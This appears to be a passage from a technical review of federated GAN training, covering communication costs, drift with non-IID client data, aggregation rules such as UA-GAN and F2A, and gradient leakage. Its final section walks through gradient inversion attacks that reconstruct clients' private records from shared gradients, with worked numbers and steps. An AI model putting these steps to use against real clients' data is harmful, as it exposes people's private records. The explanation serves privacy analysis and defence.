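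They put the cost of a central generator at 2 × 2M in every step, with no division by K, because the generator needs fresh feedback each time it updates. That figure assumes that whole networks travel. An MD-GAN client instead receives two batches and returns feedback on one, which makes 3bd numbers per step for batches of b samples with d numbers each. Full sharing therefore sends less whenever

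K > 4M / (3bd)

In Hardy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the two networks together are 17.5 MB and a batch of 10 images is 0.12 MB. At these sizes, full sharing sends less data if the clients average their networks less than once every 100 steps. With batches of 100 images, the threshold is 10 steps.

### A worked example

That experiment had 10 clients with 5,000 images each and ran for 50,000 training steps. FL-GAN clients averaged their networks once per epoch, and MD-GAN clients swapped discriminators once per epoch. With batches of 10, an epoch takes 500 steps, so training lasted 100 epochs.

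An FL-GAN client downloaded 17.5 MB and uploaded 17.5 MB in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 3.5 GB. An MD-GAN client exchanged only 0.23 MB in each direction per step, but this came to 23 GB over 50,000 steps (1,000 epochs with batches of 100). The client also sent its 6.34 MB discriminator to another client 100 times.

| Traffic per client | FL-GAN, batch 10 | MD-GAN, batch 10 | FL-GAN, batch 100 | MD-GAN, batch 100 |
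|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message in each direction | 17.5 MB | 0.23 MB | 17.5 MB | 2.30 MB |
| Exchanges with the server | 100 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Total exchanged with the server | 3.5 GB | 23 GB | 35 GB | 230 GB |
| Discriminators sent to other clients | None | 0.63 GB | None | 6.3 GB |

With batches of 10, each MD-GAN message is 76 times smaller than an FL-GAN message, but MD-GAN sends 6.6 times as much data in total. The ratio between the totals is the same with batches of 100, because MD-GAN's messages become ten times larger and FL-GAN's clients finish an epoch in a tenth of the steps, so they average their models ten times as often.

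In one epoch, an MD-GAN client exchanges about three times the size of its own dataset, regardless of batch size. For 5,000 images stored as 32-bit numbers, this is about 180 MB, compared with 35 MB for FL-GAN. If each client held fewer than about 600 images, MD-GAN would exchange less data than FL-GAN, even counting the discriminator swaps.

Neither design saves bandwidth compared with pooling the data, so the reason to use one is to keep the images on site. At one byte per colour value, a client's 5,000 images take up about 15 MB, less than a single FL-GAN upload.

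The MD-GAN paper is inconsistent about the size of its CIFAR-10 model, but the conclusion is the same either way. Its parameter counts for the two networks, 628,110 and 100,203, imply 2.9 MB, while it gives the size as 17.5 MB. The larger figure is probably right, because the six convolutional layers listed for the discriminator would alone have about 1.6 million parameters. With the smaller figure, FL-GAN's total would fall to about 0.6 GB and MD-GAN would look even worse by comparison.

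The upload figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, a client returns feedback on one batch, which is 0.12 MB for 10 images, but the table of measured traffic lists 0.23 MB. Using the smaller upload reduces MD-GAN's total to about 17 GB, still five times FL-GAN's.

Zhang and colleagues present their central-generator design, UA-GAN, as much more efficient because its clients never swap models. In this example, dropping swaps would save only about 5% of MD-GAN's traffic, counting the discriminators a client both sends and receives. Nearly all the traffic comes from the exchange at every step.

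### Sending only the discriminator

In PS-FedGAN, the server builds an identical copy of each client's generator, so clients don't have to upload it. Wijesinghe and colleagues count 2.98 million parameters per message on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.8 million for sending both networks. The count falls from 3 to 1.5 million on MNIST, from 5 to 1.5 million on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and from 2 to 0.7 million on SVHN (photographed house numbers).

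These savings hold only against a system that sends both networks as often as PS-FedGAN sends its discriminator, which is after every training step. At 4 bytes per parameter, the CIFAR-10 discriminator is about 12 MB, so a run as long as that of Hardy and colleagues would upload about 600 GB per client. Full sharing with the same networks moves 13.6 million parameters per averaging, counting both directions, so it sends less than PS-FedGAN if clients average at most once every five steps. PS-FedGAN can't send its discriminator less often, because the server's copy of the generator has to take every step that the client's generator takes.

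### Latency

Frequent messages also slow training, because each one has to cross the network before training can continue. If a message and its reply take 50 milliseconds to travel, regardless of size, travel time would total about 42 minutes for MD-GAN's 50,000 exchanges and five seconds for FL-GAN's 100 rounds. Transferring the data over a 10-megabit-per-second link would add about five hours for 23 GB and about 47 minutes for 3.5 GB.

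Splitting the networks between client and server makes this worse. HuSCF-GAN's sixteen transmissions per iteration make eight round trips. At 50 milliseconds each, these would add more than five hours over 50,000 iterations if they ran one after another. Tawfilis and colleagues therefore choose where to cut the networks by estimating how long an iteration will take. The estimate uses each client's computing power and link speed, and includes the time to transmit each part's activations and gradients. A genetic algorithm then picks four cut points per client to minimize the time for the whole iteration.

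In a synchronous design, the server and the other clients wait for the slowest client. Hardy and colleagues suggest that the MD-GAN server could instead update the generator whenever feedback arrives from any one client. But the generator may have changed since it produced the samples that the client evaluated. They note that ordinary distributed training still works with such stale updates if the learning rate is adjusted, but they did not test this on a GAN.

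### Computation on the clients

MD-GAN's advantage is that it roughly halves the clients' computation. Hardy and colleagues base that figure on the generator and discriminator usually being similar in size. Rasouli and colleagues similarly estimate that full sharing roughly doubles a client's computation compared with a central generator. Both figures come from counting operations. Hardy and colleagues emulated all the clients on GPU servers, so they have no timings from real devices.

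MD-GAN moves work from the clients to the server, and this work grows with the number of distinct batches the server generates. To limit it, Hardy and colleagues used either one batch or about log N batches for N clients. In full sharing, the server only averages parameters.

The better design therefore depends on the clients' computing power and connections. Two hospitals with fast computers and a slow or metered connection should share both the generator and the discriminator, and average them rarely. A central generator suits clients with weak processors on a fast local network, if they can stay connected throughout training.

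### Clients that drop out

A central generator depends on its clients at every step, so Hardy and colleagues tested what happens when clients fail. They crashed one of ten MD-GAN clients every 5,000 steps, removing that client's images from training each time, until no clients remained at step 50,000.

On MNIST, the crashes made no significant difference, and the fully connected network ended with the best FID of the runs compared. On CIFAR-10, the results began to fall behind at about the first crash. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to the generator losing part of the data before it had time to learn the distribution. The scores still remained comparable to those of a GAN trained on one machine until eight of the ten clients had crashed.

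This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The images were split at random, so each crash removed a tenth of the data without removing any particular kind of image. If one hospital held all the examples of a rare disease, losing it would probably do more damage. Hardy and colleagues also did not crash FL-GAN's clients, so the experiment doesn't show which design is more robust.

Full sharing has one advantage when connections fail, because the server keeps the latest average of both networks and can continue from it. But Rasouli and colleagues assume in their convergence proof that every client takes part in every averaging step. PS-FedGAN is the most fragile, because one lost message can make the two copies of a generator diverge. Wijesinghe and colleagues leave unreliable connections to future work.

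### Sharing fewer networks and averaging less often

The simplest way to reduce the traffic of full sharing is to keep one network on each client. *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems* (Milasheuski, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of doing this in a system that detects faults in industrial equipment. Five simulated sites trained generative models on sensor readings from normal operation, and the models then flagged readings they could not reproduce well. One model, TAnoWGAN, is a Wasserstein GAN. Another, FedSW-TSAD, adds a third network that forecasts the next readings, and clients shared this network only under full sharing.

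The table shows how much data each client sends and receives in total per round, along with the F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms into one number where 1 is perfect.

| Networks shared | TAnoWGAN traffic | TAnoWGAN F1 | FedSW-TSAD traffic | FedSW-TSAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.69 MB | 0.828 | 10.75 MB | 0.810 |
| Critic only | 3.78 MB | 0.818 | 1.05 MB | 0.813 |
| Generator only | 3.91 MB | 0.778 | 3.09 MB | 0.749 |
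| None | 0 | 0.698 | 0 | 0.746 |

Sharing only the critic cut FedSW-TSAD's traffic by 90% without lowering its score. Most of that saving came from keeping the forecasting network on each device. Sharing only the critic also halved TAnoWGAN's traffic and lowered its F1 by 0.01, less than the variation between repeated runs. On a 10-megabit link, communication in each TAnoWGAN round took 3.03 seconds instead of 6.15.

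Sharing only the generator was worse in both cases, and for FedSW-TSAD it was hardly better than not cooperating. Fan and Liu found the opposite on images, where sharing the generator worked much better than sharing the discriminator. But they judged images from a single averaged generator, while each industrial site kept its own version of the unshared network and used the critic as part of its fault detector. For fault detection, sites can therefore send the least data and still get good results by sharing only the critic, the one network that trains directly on real data.

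On the same data, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress readings and reconstruct them, reached an F1 of 0.909 with 3.79 MB of traffic per round when clients shared only its encoder. A diffusion model reached 0.884 with 3.82 MB when they shared only its decoder. Both scored higher than either GAN at any level of traffic. Milasheuski and colleagues caution that this result applies only to the GANs and settings they tested. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro similarly found in their survey that recent federated diffusion models converged better and required less communication than well-known federated GANs.

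Averaging less often reduces traffic more than leaving out a network does. Traffic is inversely proportional to K, so going from K = 10 to K = 6,000, the range that Rasouli and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, reduces it 600-fold. In the worked example, K = 6,000 would leave eight averagings and about 0.3 GB per client. Sample quality limits how large K can be, and it depends on how far the clients' models drift apart between averagings.

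### Compressing the messages

Quantisation sends each number with fewer bits. A common method rounds each number up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the original number. If the allowed values are 0, 0.5 and 1, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.3. Rounding adds noise to the gradients, and wider gaps between the allowed values add more.

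Nguyen, Markov and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Quantization for Quantized Optimistic Dual Averaging*, choose the allowed values separately for different types of layer, with finer ones for layers that have more influence on the result. In games such as GAN training, the two networks can keep reacting to each other's changes without settling. One remedy is to compute an extra gradient before every update, which in distributed training means an extra exchange. Their method avoids this exchange because it needs only one gradient per update. Training a Wasserstein GAN on 12 or more GPUs was up to 150% faster than with either no compression or an earlier method that used the same values for every layer.

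This result measures time rather than bytes sent, on GPUs that synchronise at every step. Federated clients that average every few hundred steps spend a smaller share of their time communicating, so they would probably gain less speed, though they would still send fewer bytes.

Some methods also store what compression discards and add it to the next message. This is called error feedback too, but it is unrelated to the feedback that MD-GAN clients send. *A Distributed Training Algorithm of Generative Adversarial Networks with Quantized Gradients* (2020) combines it with quantised gradients and reports only slightly worse results than uncompressed training. Waiting for all machines to synchronise still kept training slower than the theory predicts.

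Sparsification sends only the largest changes and leaves the rest at zero. Milasheuski and colleagues point out that clients could first choose which network to share and then sparsify or quantise it, but leave testing the combination to future work.

MD-GAN's messages should be compressible too. Hardy and colleagues suggest ordinary image compression for the synthetic samples and gradient compression for the feedback, but they test neither. Sending the images with 8 bits per colour value instead of 32 would cut the download to a quarter of its size and the total in the worked example from about 17 GB to about 9 GB, which is still more than twice FL-GAN's total.

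### Uploading once

One-shot training reduces communication the most, because each client trains alone to the end and uploads only once. In *OFPP-GAN* (2024), each client trains a GAN for 50 local rounds with differential privacy and then uploads its generator, and the server averages the generators. The conventional system it is compared with uploads after each of 50 rounds, so OFPP-GAN makes 98% fewer uploads. Computation is about the same, because clients train for 50 rounds in both systems. As the number of clients rose from 3 to 10, OFPP-GAN's communication overhead stayed roughly flat, while the conventional system's increased.

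Sending less data can lower image quality. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, OFPP-GAN's images got worse as the number of clients increased. It produced better images than the conventional system when the clients held similar data, but it had trouble when their data differed strongly. Because averaging happens only once, the clients can't correct the drift between their generators.

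Other one-shot systems avoid averaging by using each client's generator to produce synthetic data. *FederatedFactory* (2026) reports cutting network traffic by more than 99.4%, from over 100,000 MB to about 1,000 MB. Local computation rises at least tenfold, from between 10^16 and 10^17 operations to between 10^18 and 10^20. Hospitals with idle GPUs may be able to handle the added computation, but it is too much for phones.

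A single upload can still be large. In *Feature-Aware One-Shot Federated Learning via Hierarchical Token Sequences* (2026), which trains a classifier from synthetic data, the generator takes up 144 MB, and a client uploads at most 167 MB including its local classifier. A client can upload synthetic samples instead of the generator when they take up less space. At about 15 KB each, they do so up to roughly 9,500 samples.

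The newest one-shot systems do not train a generator. *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the server's existing diffusion model to produce training data for a classifier. Each client uploads about 1,000 parameters, compared with 1.18 million for the earlier method with the smallest upload among those tested. Its computation takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 22.4 seconds for the fastest earlier method. This works only if the pre-trained model can already produce data similar to the clients', which is more likely for everyday photographs than for an unusual type of medical scan.

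## Does training still work when clients hold different data?

Training usually still works, but the samples get worse as the clients' data become more different, and the generator tends to miss kinds of data that only a few clients hold. Fan and Liu measured the decline on CIFAR-10 with full sharing, averaging after every epoch. For each of the ten classes, they gave a fraction p of the images to one randomly chosen client and spread the rest among the others. The table shows how often a separate classifier assigned a generated image to the requested class.

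| Clients | Random halves | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.432 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.456 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

At p = 0.9, every federation did worse than a single client that scored 0.40 after training alone on a random half of the images. Adding clients helped when each held a random half but hurt at p = 0.9. Fan and Liu attribute this to the clients' parameters diverging faster when more clients hold skewed data. But in the skewed settings the clients divided one dataset, so six clients held about a sixth each instead of half, and these smaller local datasets may explain some of the drop.

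### Drift and disagreement

Under full sharing, the clients' networks drift apart between rounds of averaging. For example, suppose a generator outputs one number for negative noise and another for positive noise, and one client's data all lie at −10 while the other's all lie at +10. Trained on the pooled data, this generator could learn to output −10 for half of the noise and +10 for the other half. If the clients train separately for long enough, the first client's generator outputs −10 for all noise and the second's outputs +10. The server then averages the parameters and gets a generator that always outputs 0, which appears in neither client's data.

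A central generator can't drift in this way, because only one copy exists. But each client still trains its own discriminator on its own records, so that discriminator rejects even a perfect image of a class the client lacks. If one hospital in ten holds all the scans of a rare disease, the other nine hospitals' discriminators push the generator away from making such scans. Full sharing has this problem too, because each client's generator trains against that client's discriminator.

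### Averaging scores and averaging odds

The obvious way to settle the disagreement is to average the discriminators' scores, but this gives the wrong answer even when every discriminator is perfect. Suppose that at some point x, two clients with equally large datasets have data densities of 0.8 and 0.1, and the generator's density is 0.4. The optimal discriminator is p/(p + q), so the clients' scores are

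D₁ = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.667 and D₂ = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

and their average is 0.433. The density of the pooled data at x is 0.45, so a discriminator trained on the pooled data would output 0.45/0.85 = 0.529. The two results fall on opposite sides of 1/2. The generator produces slightly too few samples near x (0.4 against 0.45), which is what 0.529 indicates. A score of 0.433 indicates that it produces too many.

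UA-GAN avoids the error by averaging the odds, D/(1 − D). The clients' odds are 0.667/0.333 = 2 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which average to 1.125. Converting back to a probability gives 1.125/2.125 = 0.529, exactly the pooled optimum. This works because the odds, p_j/q, have the same denominator for every client, while the scores' denominator, p_j + q, varies by client.

The average of the clients' scores is never higher than the correct score, because a score flattens out towards 1 as the odds rise. The more the clients disagree, the further the average falls short. For example, suppose only one of ten equal clients holds a certain class, and the generator already reproduces the pooled data perfectly. At a sample of that class, the client that holds it has ten times the generator's density, so its score is 10/11 = 0.909. The other nine scores are 0. The average is 0.091, although the correct score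 is 0.5, so averaging scores penalises a perfect generator for making samples of a class that only one client holds. Averaging the odds, which are 10 for one client and 0 for the rest, gives 1, which corresponds to the correct score of 0.5.

MD-GAN instead averages the gradients of log(1 − D), which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the clients' values of 1 − D. In the two-client example, this gives an effective score of 0.484, which is closer to 1/2 but still below it.

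### Universal Aggregation GAN

Zhang and colleagues prove that if every client's discriminator is optimal, the best distribution for UA-GAN's generator is the pooled one. Their proof uses the calculation above, then Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for an ordinary GAN.

Real discriminators are never optimal, so Zhang and colleagues also bound the error that imperfect ones cause in the generator. If every client's odds are within a fraction δ of the correct value, and δ is at most 1/8, then the generator's density is within a fraction 16δ of the correct density everywhere. An error of 1% in the odds could therefore cause an error of up to 16% in the density. Above about 6%, the bound no longer rules out a generator that leaves out part of the data. Odds are also hard to estimate precisely when a discriminator is confident. A discriminator that outputs 0.99 instead of the correct 0.98 roughly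 doubles the odds, from 49 to 99.

In the main experiment, each of ten sites held the MNIST images of a single digit and a random share of Fashion-MNIST, so every site had clothing images but only one had any 7s. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also divided both datasets at random. In the table, "averaged scores" refers to a central generator trained on the plain average of the discriminators' outputs. Accuracy is the share of real images that a classifier trained only on synthetic images labels correctly.

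| Method | FID, one digit per site | Accuracy, one digit per site | FID, random split | Accuracy, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 8.35 | 0.904 | 8.35 | 0.904 |
| UA-GAN | 24.60 | 0.883 | 11.82 | 0.908 |
| Averaged scores | 72.80 | 0.421 | 12.83 | 0.905 |
| MD-GAN | 102.00 | 0.349 | 13.63 | 0.884 |

With a random split, the choice of rule hardly matters. With one digit per site, averaging the scores produced a generator that made clothing and almost no digits, as the ten-client calculation predicts. The Inception Score did not reflect this failure, as that generator scored 4.24 and the real images scored 3.62.

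MD-GAN did even worse here, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that swapping discriminators destabilised training. This is plausible because a discriminator that has learned to accept 3s may move to a site that has none and learn to reject them. Hardy and colleagues had tested swapping only on data split at random.

UA-GAN's lead shrank when the sites were smaller. Zhang and colleagues split each site into five, giving 50 sites with 2,380 images each. UA-GAN's FID rose to 53.26 and its accuracy fell to 0.626, while the other two methods had FIDs of about 90 and accuracies below 0.5. Discriminators trained on so few images probably estimate the odds badly, which is the weakness the bound describes.

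### How far full sharing can drift

UA-GAN's theorem doesn't apply to full sharing, where the server averages parameters instead of scores. For that design, Rasouli and colleagues prove a convergence result for FedGAN, in which clients average both networks every K steps. They assume that:

- the gradients change smoothly, at a rate of at most L as the parameters change;
- the learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite;
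- the random error from using small batches averages out to zero;
- the parameters stay bounded;
- the batch noise is at most σ_g for the discriminator's gradient and σ_h for the generator's, and each client's discriminator gradient differs from the pooled-data gradient by at most μ_g.

The last assumption accounts for differences between clients' data, and it has no counterpart to μ_g for the generator. The generator's loss contains no real data, so clients with identical parameters have the same expected generator gradient, and their generators diverge only because their discriminators do.

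The proof compares each client with an imaginary GAN that starts from the same averaged parameters and trains on the pooled data. In each step, the existing gap between the two grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2aL, where a is the learning rate, and the gradient errors add at most a(σ_g + σ_h + μ_g). Summing these contributions over n steps bounds the expected gap by

(σ_g + σ_h + μ_g)/(2L) · [(1 + 2aL)^n − 1]

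The gap grows roughly in proportion to n at first and exponentially later. If 2aL = 0.01, the factor in square brackets is 0.22 after 20 steps and about 144 after 500.

Averaging then cancels some of the drift, because the clients' deviations from the pooled gradient point in different directions. Rasouli and colleagues' bound for the averaged model subtracts aKμ_g. On the same scale as the bracket, this removes 0.20 of the 0.22 that differing data contribute when averaging is frequent (K = 20), but only 5 of the 144 when it is infrequent (K = 500).

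The theorem still holds for any fixed K because the learning rate keeps shrinking. If 2aL falls to 0.0001, the factor for K = 500 is only 0.05. As the steps get smaller, FedGAN's averaged parameters follow the same differential equation as those of a GAN trained on the pooled data.

The theorem doesn't establish that the equation leads to a stable point, which depends on separate results about ordinary GANs. Rasouli and colleagues state that FedGAN and central training may still end at different points. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence or show that the samples at the end point are good. It covers plain gradient steps with shrinking learning rates, while the experiments used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate set at 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

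### What happened in practice

On CIFAR-10, Rasouli and colleagues gave each of five clients two of the ten classes and tried K = 10, 20, 100, 500, 3,000 and 6,000. They compared FedGAN with a baseline that used one central generator and averaged the clients' discriminators after every update. They plotted the FIDs without listing the values. Even for large K, FedGAN's curves stay close to the baseline's, except for a gap at the tail, which they don't explain.

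At K = 6,000 with batches of 64, a client goes through its 10,000 images about 38 times between averaging steps. With 2aL = 0.01, the drift factor would be around 10²⁶, so the bound is too loose to be useful for this run. It is a worst case, and real networks evidently drift far less. Rasouli and colleagues list explaining this robustness as an open problem.

FedGAN tolerated infrequent averaging on one particular split, but the experiment had no run with randomly divided data for comparison, so it doesn't show that FedGAN tolerates differing data. Fan and Liu varied the skew, with the averaging interval fixed at one epoch, and quality fell.

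In Rasouli and colleagues' simplest test, the real data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each of five clients holds one fifth of that range. The generator multiplies its noise by a single parameter θ, and the discriminator is ψx². For K = 1, 5, 20 and 50, training ended at the known solution, θ = 1 and ψ = 0, as central training does. Rasouli and colleagues caution that federated and central training do not, in general, end at the same point. FedGAN also matched the central generator closely on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, with five clients that held different combinations of glasses, sex, smile and age.

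Full sharing can also fail when the clients' data have the same distribution. Hardy and colleagues split MNIST at random, and FL-GAN still failed to converge with fully connected networks, so that failure isn't evidence about non-IID data. The drift bound allows for such a failure, since σ_g and σ_h remain even when μ_g is zero, but it doesn't explain why convolutional networks converged on the same data.

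### Following the most lenient discriminator

A discriminator may reject a sample only because its client has no data of that kind, but one that accepts a sample has probably trained on something similar. *Decentralized Learning of Generative Adversarial Networks from Non-iid Data* (Yonetani, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces Forgiver-First Update (F2U), which trains a central generator against whichever discriminator gives each sample the highest score. In the two-client example, the generator would train on the score of 0.667 and ignore the 0.2.

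With optimal discriminators, a generator trained with F2U provably learns the distribution proportional to the largest client density at each point, max_j p_j(x), rather than the pooled distribution. Suppose there are ten equally large hospitals, nine with identical data and one with only a rare disease that the others never see. The disease makes up 10% of the pooled records but 50% of the distribution learned under F2U, because the nine identical hospitals count only once. That helps if the aim is varied training images, but it would mislead anyone who used the synthetic data to estimate how common the disease is.

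Following a single discriminator also makes training noisy, so Yonetani and colleagues propose a softer version, Forgiver-First Aggregation (F2A). It averages the scores with weights proportional to exp(λD_j). At λ = 0 this is the plain average, and as λ grows it approaches the maximum. Training adjusts λ along with the generator and penalizes large values. The derivative of the combined score with respect to λ is the weighted variance of the clients' scores, so λ rises when the discriminators disagree. On MNIST with no shared classes, λ settled at about 3.6, which would give a score of 0.59 in the two-client example.

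The table shows the median FID over several training settings with five clients. CINIC-10 is a larger set of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. With "no overlap", each client held two classes that no other client had. With "some overlap", each client held four classes, and each class was held by two clients.

| Method | MNIST, no overlap | MNIST, some overlap | MNIST, same classes | CINIC-10, no overlap | CINIC-10, some overlap | CINIC-10, same classes |
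|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-GAN | 38.4 | 34.3 | 11.9 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 23.3 |
| F2U | 22.2 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 42.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| F2A | 19.0 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 30.6 | 26.1 | 27.8 |

A GAN trained on pooled data scored 19.4 on MNIST and 23.8 on CINIC-10. F2A closed the gap on MNIST and narrowed it on CINIC-10. When clients' classes did not overlap, F2U was worse than MD-GAN on CINIC-10, and its results ranged from 27.6 to 59.8 depending on the settings. When all clients held the same classes, MD-GAN's plain averaging was best on both datasets, so leniency makes results worse when there is no disagreement to resolve.

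The method also depends on spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a discriminator's score can change. Without it, F2A's FID on MNIST without overlap rose from 19.0 to 74.7.

### Weighting and clustering the clients

Other systems change how much weight each client gets. According to Seo and colleagues, IFL-GAN weights each client by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between images from the global model and images from that client's own generator, which improves quality and stability. MMD measures how far apart two sets of images are by comparing the averages of their features. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro describe IFL-GAN as a replacement for ordinary parameter averaging. FeGAN, an earlier system, instead compares clients' label distributions, which clients must disclose to the server.

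HuSCF-GAN, the split-network system of Tawfilis and colleagues, avoids that disclosure by grouping clients according to their discriminator activations. The first two averagings are plain FedAvg, to give the networks time to learn useful features. After that, the weight of client k within its group is proportional to

n_k · exp(−β · KL_k)

where n_k is the number of records, KL_k measures how far the client's activations are from those of the rest of its group, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A client loses half its weight when β · KL_k reaches 0.69.

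This rule reduces the influence of unusual clients, whereas F2U lets an unusual client decide the score wherever it alone recognises a sample. Clustering limits the harm, because a hospital with different scans can join a group of similar hospitals instead of being outweighed by all the others. But a client that is unusual within its own group still has less influence, even if it holds the only examples of something important. Clients in different groups also end up with different outer layers, so training produces several related generators instead of one that covers everything.

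Tawfilis and colleagues compared the whole system with MD-GAN, FedGAN and three other designs. In the version published in 2026, they report classification metrics that were 10% better on average, and up to 60% better when the clients' data came from different domains and were non-IID. FIDs on higher-resolution images were 2 to 70 times lower. A ratio of 70 probably means that a competing design failed outright on that dataset, so the 10% average gain is a better guide to what clustering and weighting achieve.

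### Doing without the discriminator

PRISM avoids disagreement between discriminators by not using any. Each client matches image features directly and uploads a mask of bits. Seo and colleagues compared PRISM with two GANs, using ten clients with non-IID data. Multi-FLGAN trains several generators and discriminators and keeps the best. The last row is a variant of PRISM that sends some scores as well as bits. Its messages are about as large as MD-GAN's.

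| Method | FID, MNIST | FID, Fashion-MNIST | FID, CelebA | FID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-GAN | 37.8 | 55.5 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
| Multi-FLGAN | 32.1 | 125.9 | 314.8 | 163.1 |
| PRISM | 9.7 | 32.8 | 21.9 | 61.1 |
| PRISM with some scores | 7.0 | 29.0 | 13.0 | 35.5 |

The basic version of PRISM beat MD-GAN on the two simple datasets and lost to it on the two harder ones, while the variant beat it on all four. Drift still affects PRISM, because each client adjusts its scores alone between rounds. To counter it, the server blends each new average of the masks with an earlier one, giving the new average less weight as successive masks become more alike. Removing this blending raised the basic version's FID from 9.7 to 15.2 on MNIST and from 61.1 to 68.4 on CIFAR-10.

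## How can a shared gradient reveal the data behind it?

A client computes its discriminator's gradient from its records and the discriminator's current parameters. The server usually knows those parameters, so it can try to work backwards from the gradient to the records. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that an earlier system for joint training could leak participants' data to an honest-but-curious server in this way. For some networks, the server can recover the data just by dividing one part of the gradient by another.

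### Recovering a record by division

Consider a fully connected layer, which computes a = Wx + b from an input x. Neuron j has its own row of weights, W_j, and its own bias, b_j, and outputs

a_j = W_j · x + b_j

Write δ_j for the derivative of the loss with respect to a_j. By the chain rule,

gradient for W_j = δ_j · x and gradient for b_j = δ_j

Dividing neuron j's weight gradient by its bias gradient cancels δ_j and leaves x. The layers after this one affect only δ_j, so the division works however many there are. It needs only one neuron whose δ_j is not zero.

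For example, take a discriminator with a single neuron, weights w = (0.5, −0.2) and bias b = 0, and a real sample x = (0.8, 0.3). The neuron outputs 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.34, which the sigmoid function turns into D(x) = 0.584. The loss on a real sample is −log D(x), and its derivative with respect to the neuron's output is D(x) − 1 = −0.416. The client therefore computes

- gradient for w: −0.416 · (0.8, 0.3) = (−0.333, −0.125)
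- gradient for b: −0.416

Dividing the two numbers in the first line by the number in the second gives (0.8, 0.3), which is the real sample.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that an observer can always reconstruct a single input to a fully connected network from its gradient, barring zero gradients. They also showed that this works for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, where it recovers the layer's input instead of the original record. If a discriminator processes an image with other layers before a final fully connected one, its gradient reveals the features that enter the final layer.

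Without the bias, the observer in the one-neuron example sees only (−0.333, −0.125), which gives the direction of x but not its length. Two inputs, (0.8, 0.3) and (7.08, 2.66), produce this same gradient, but an observer who knows that the values lie between 0 and 1 can rule out the larger one. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* that such pairs of inputs exist even for large networks, so a gradient with more numbers than the image has pixels may still not determine the image.

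The division fails for convolutional layers, which most image networks use. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, attribute this to weight sharing. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so the filter's gradient is a sum over all positions, and dividing gives a mixture of image patches. In UFed-GAN, the client sends a gradient computed on one real batch, but the discriminator has only convolutional layers, so an attacker needs a different method.

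### Batches of real and synthetic samples

Most discriminator gradients combine contributions from real and synthetic samples. If the example also includes the synthetic sample (0.2, 0.6), the neuron outputs −0.02 for it, so D = 0.495. The loss on a synthetic sample is −log(1 − D), whose derivative with respect to the neuron's output is D, so the sample adds (0.099, 0.297) to the gradient for w and 0.495 to the gradient for b. The two samples' gradients sum to (−0.2336, 0.1723) for w and 0.0792 for b. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (−2.95, 2.18), which resembles neither sample.

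Bouros and Liavas (2026) explain in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that such a ratio is a weighted mixture of all the inputs in the batch, where each input's weight is its δ divided by the sum of the δs. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative. Here they are −5.25 for the real sample and 6.25 for the synthetic one, so the ratio lies on the line through the two samples but far outside the segment between them.

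An observer who knows the synthetic sample, (0.2, 0.6), can undo the mixing. The observer runs it through the discriminator to get the client's values for that sample, (0.099, 0.297) and 0.495, and subtracts them from the sums. This leaves (−0.333, −0.125) and −0.416, and dividing the first by the second returns the real sample again. Mixing in synthetic data therefore protects a client only if the observer can't work out what the synthetic data were.

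*SPEAR* (2024) can separate several real records from each other for some networks, which subtraction cannot do. It starts from the same structure, writing the gradient of a fully connected layer as a product of two matrices, one holding the δs and the other the inputs. The product's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most the batch size, and without noise the observer can usually read the batch size from it. Standard algebra splits the gradient into two factors of the right size, but these are scrambled versions of the true ones.

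To unscramble them, the attack relies on ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input. ReLU makes about half of the true δs exactly zero at the start of training, and a wrong unscrambling almost never produces so many zeros. The attack draws small sets of rows at random, computes the unscrambling each implies, and keeps those that give many zeros. By the paper's formula, a draw is useful about 2% of the time for a batch of 10 but about once in 670,000 draws for a batch of 25, so the computation needed grows exponentially with batch size. *SPEAR++* (2025) is a more scalable version of this attack.

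GAN discriminators, including UFed-GAN's, often use LeakyReLU instead of ReLU. LeakyReLU scales negative inputs down rather than setting them to zero, so the δs contain no exact zeros for this kind of attack to find. This is an inference from how the attack works, not a result from testing it on a discriminator.

### Searching for an input that matches

Gradient inversion replaces algebra with a search, so it also applies to deep and convolutional networks. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, look for an input x′ and a label y′ that would have produced the gradient that the observer saw:

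minimise over x′, y′: ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

Here ∇W is the observed gradient and ∇W′ is the gradient that the network gives for x′ and y′. The attack runs as follows.

1. Fill x′ and y′ with random numbers.
2. Run x′ through the network and compute the gradient ∇W′, as an honest client would.
3. Measure the squared distance between ∇W′ and ∇W.
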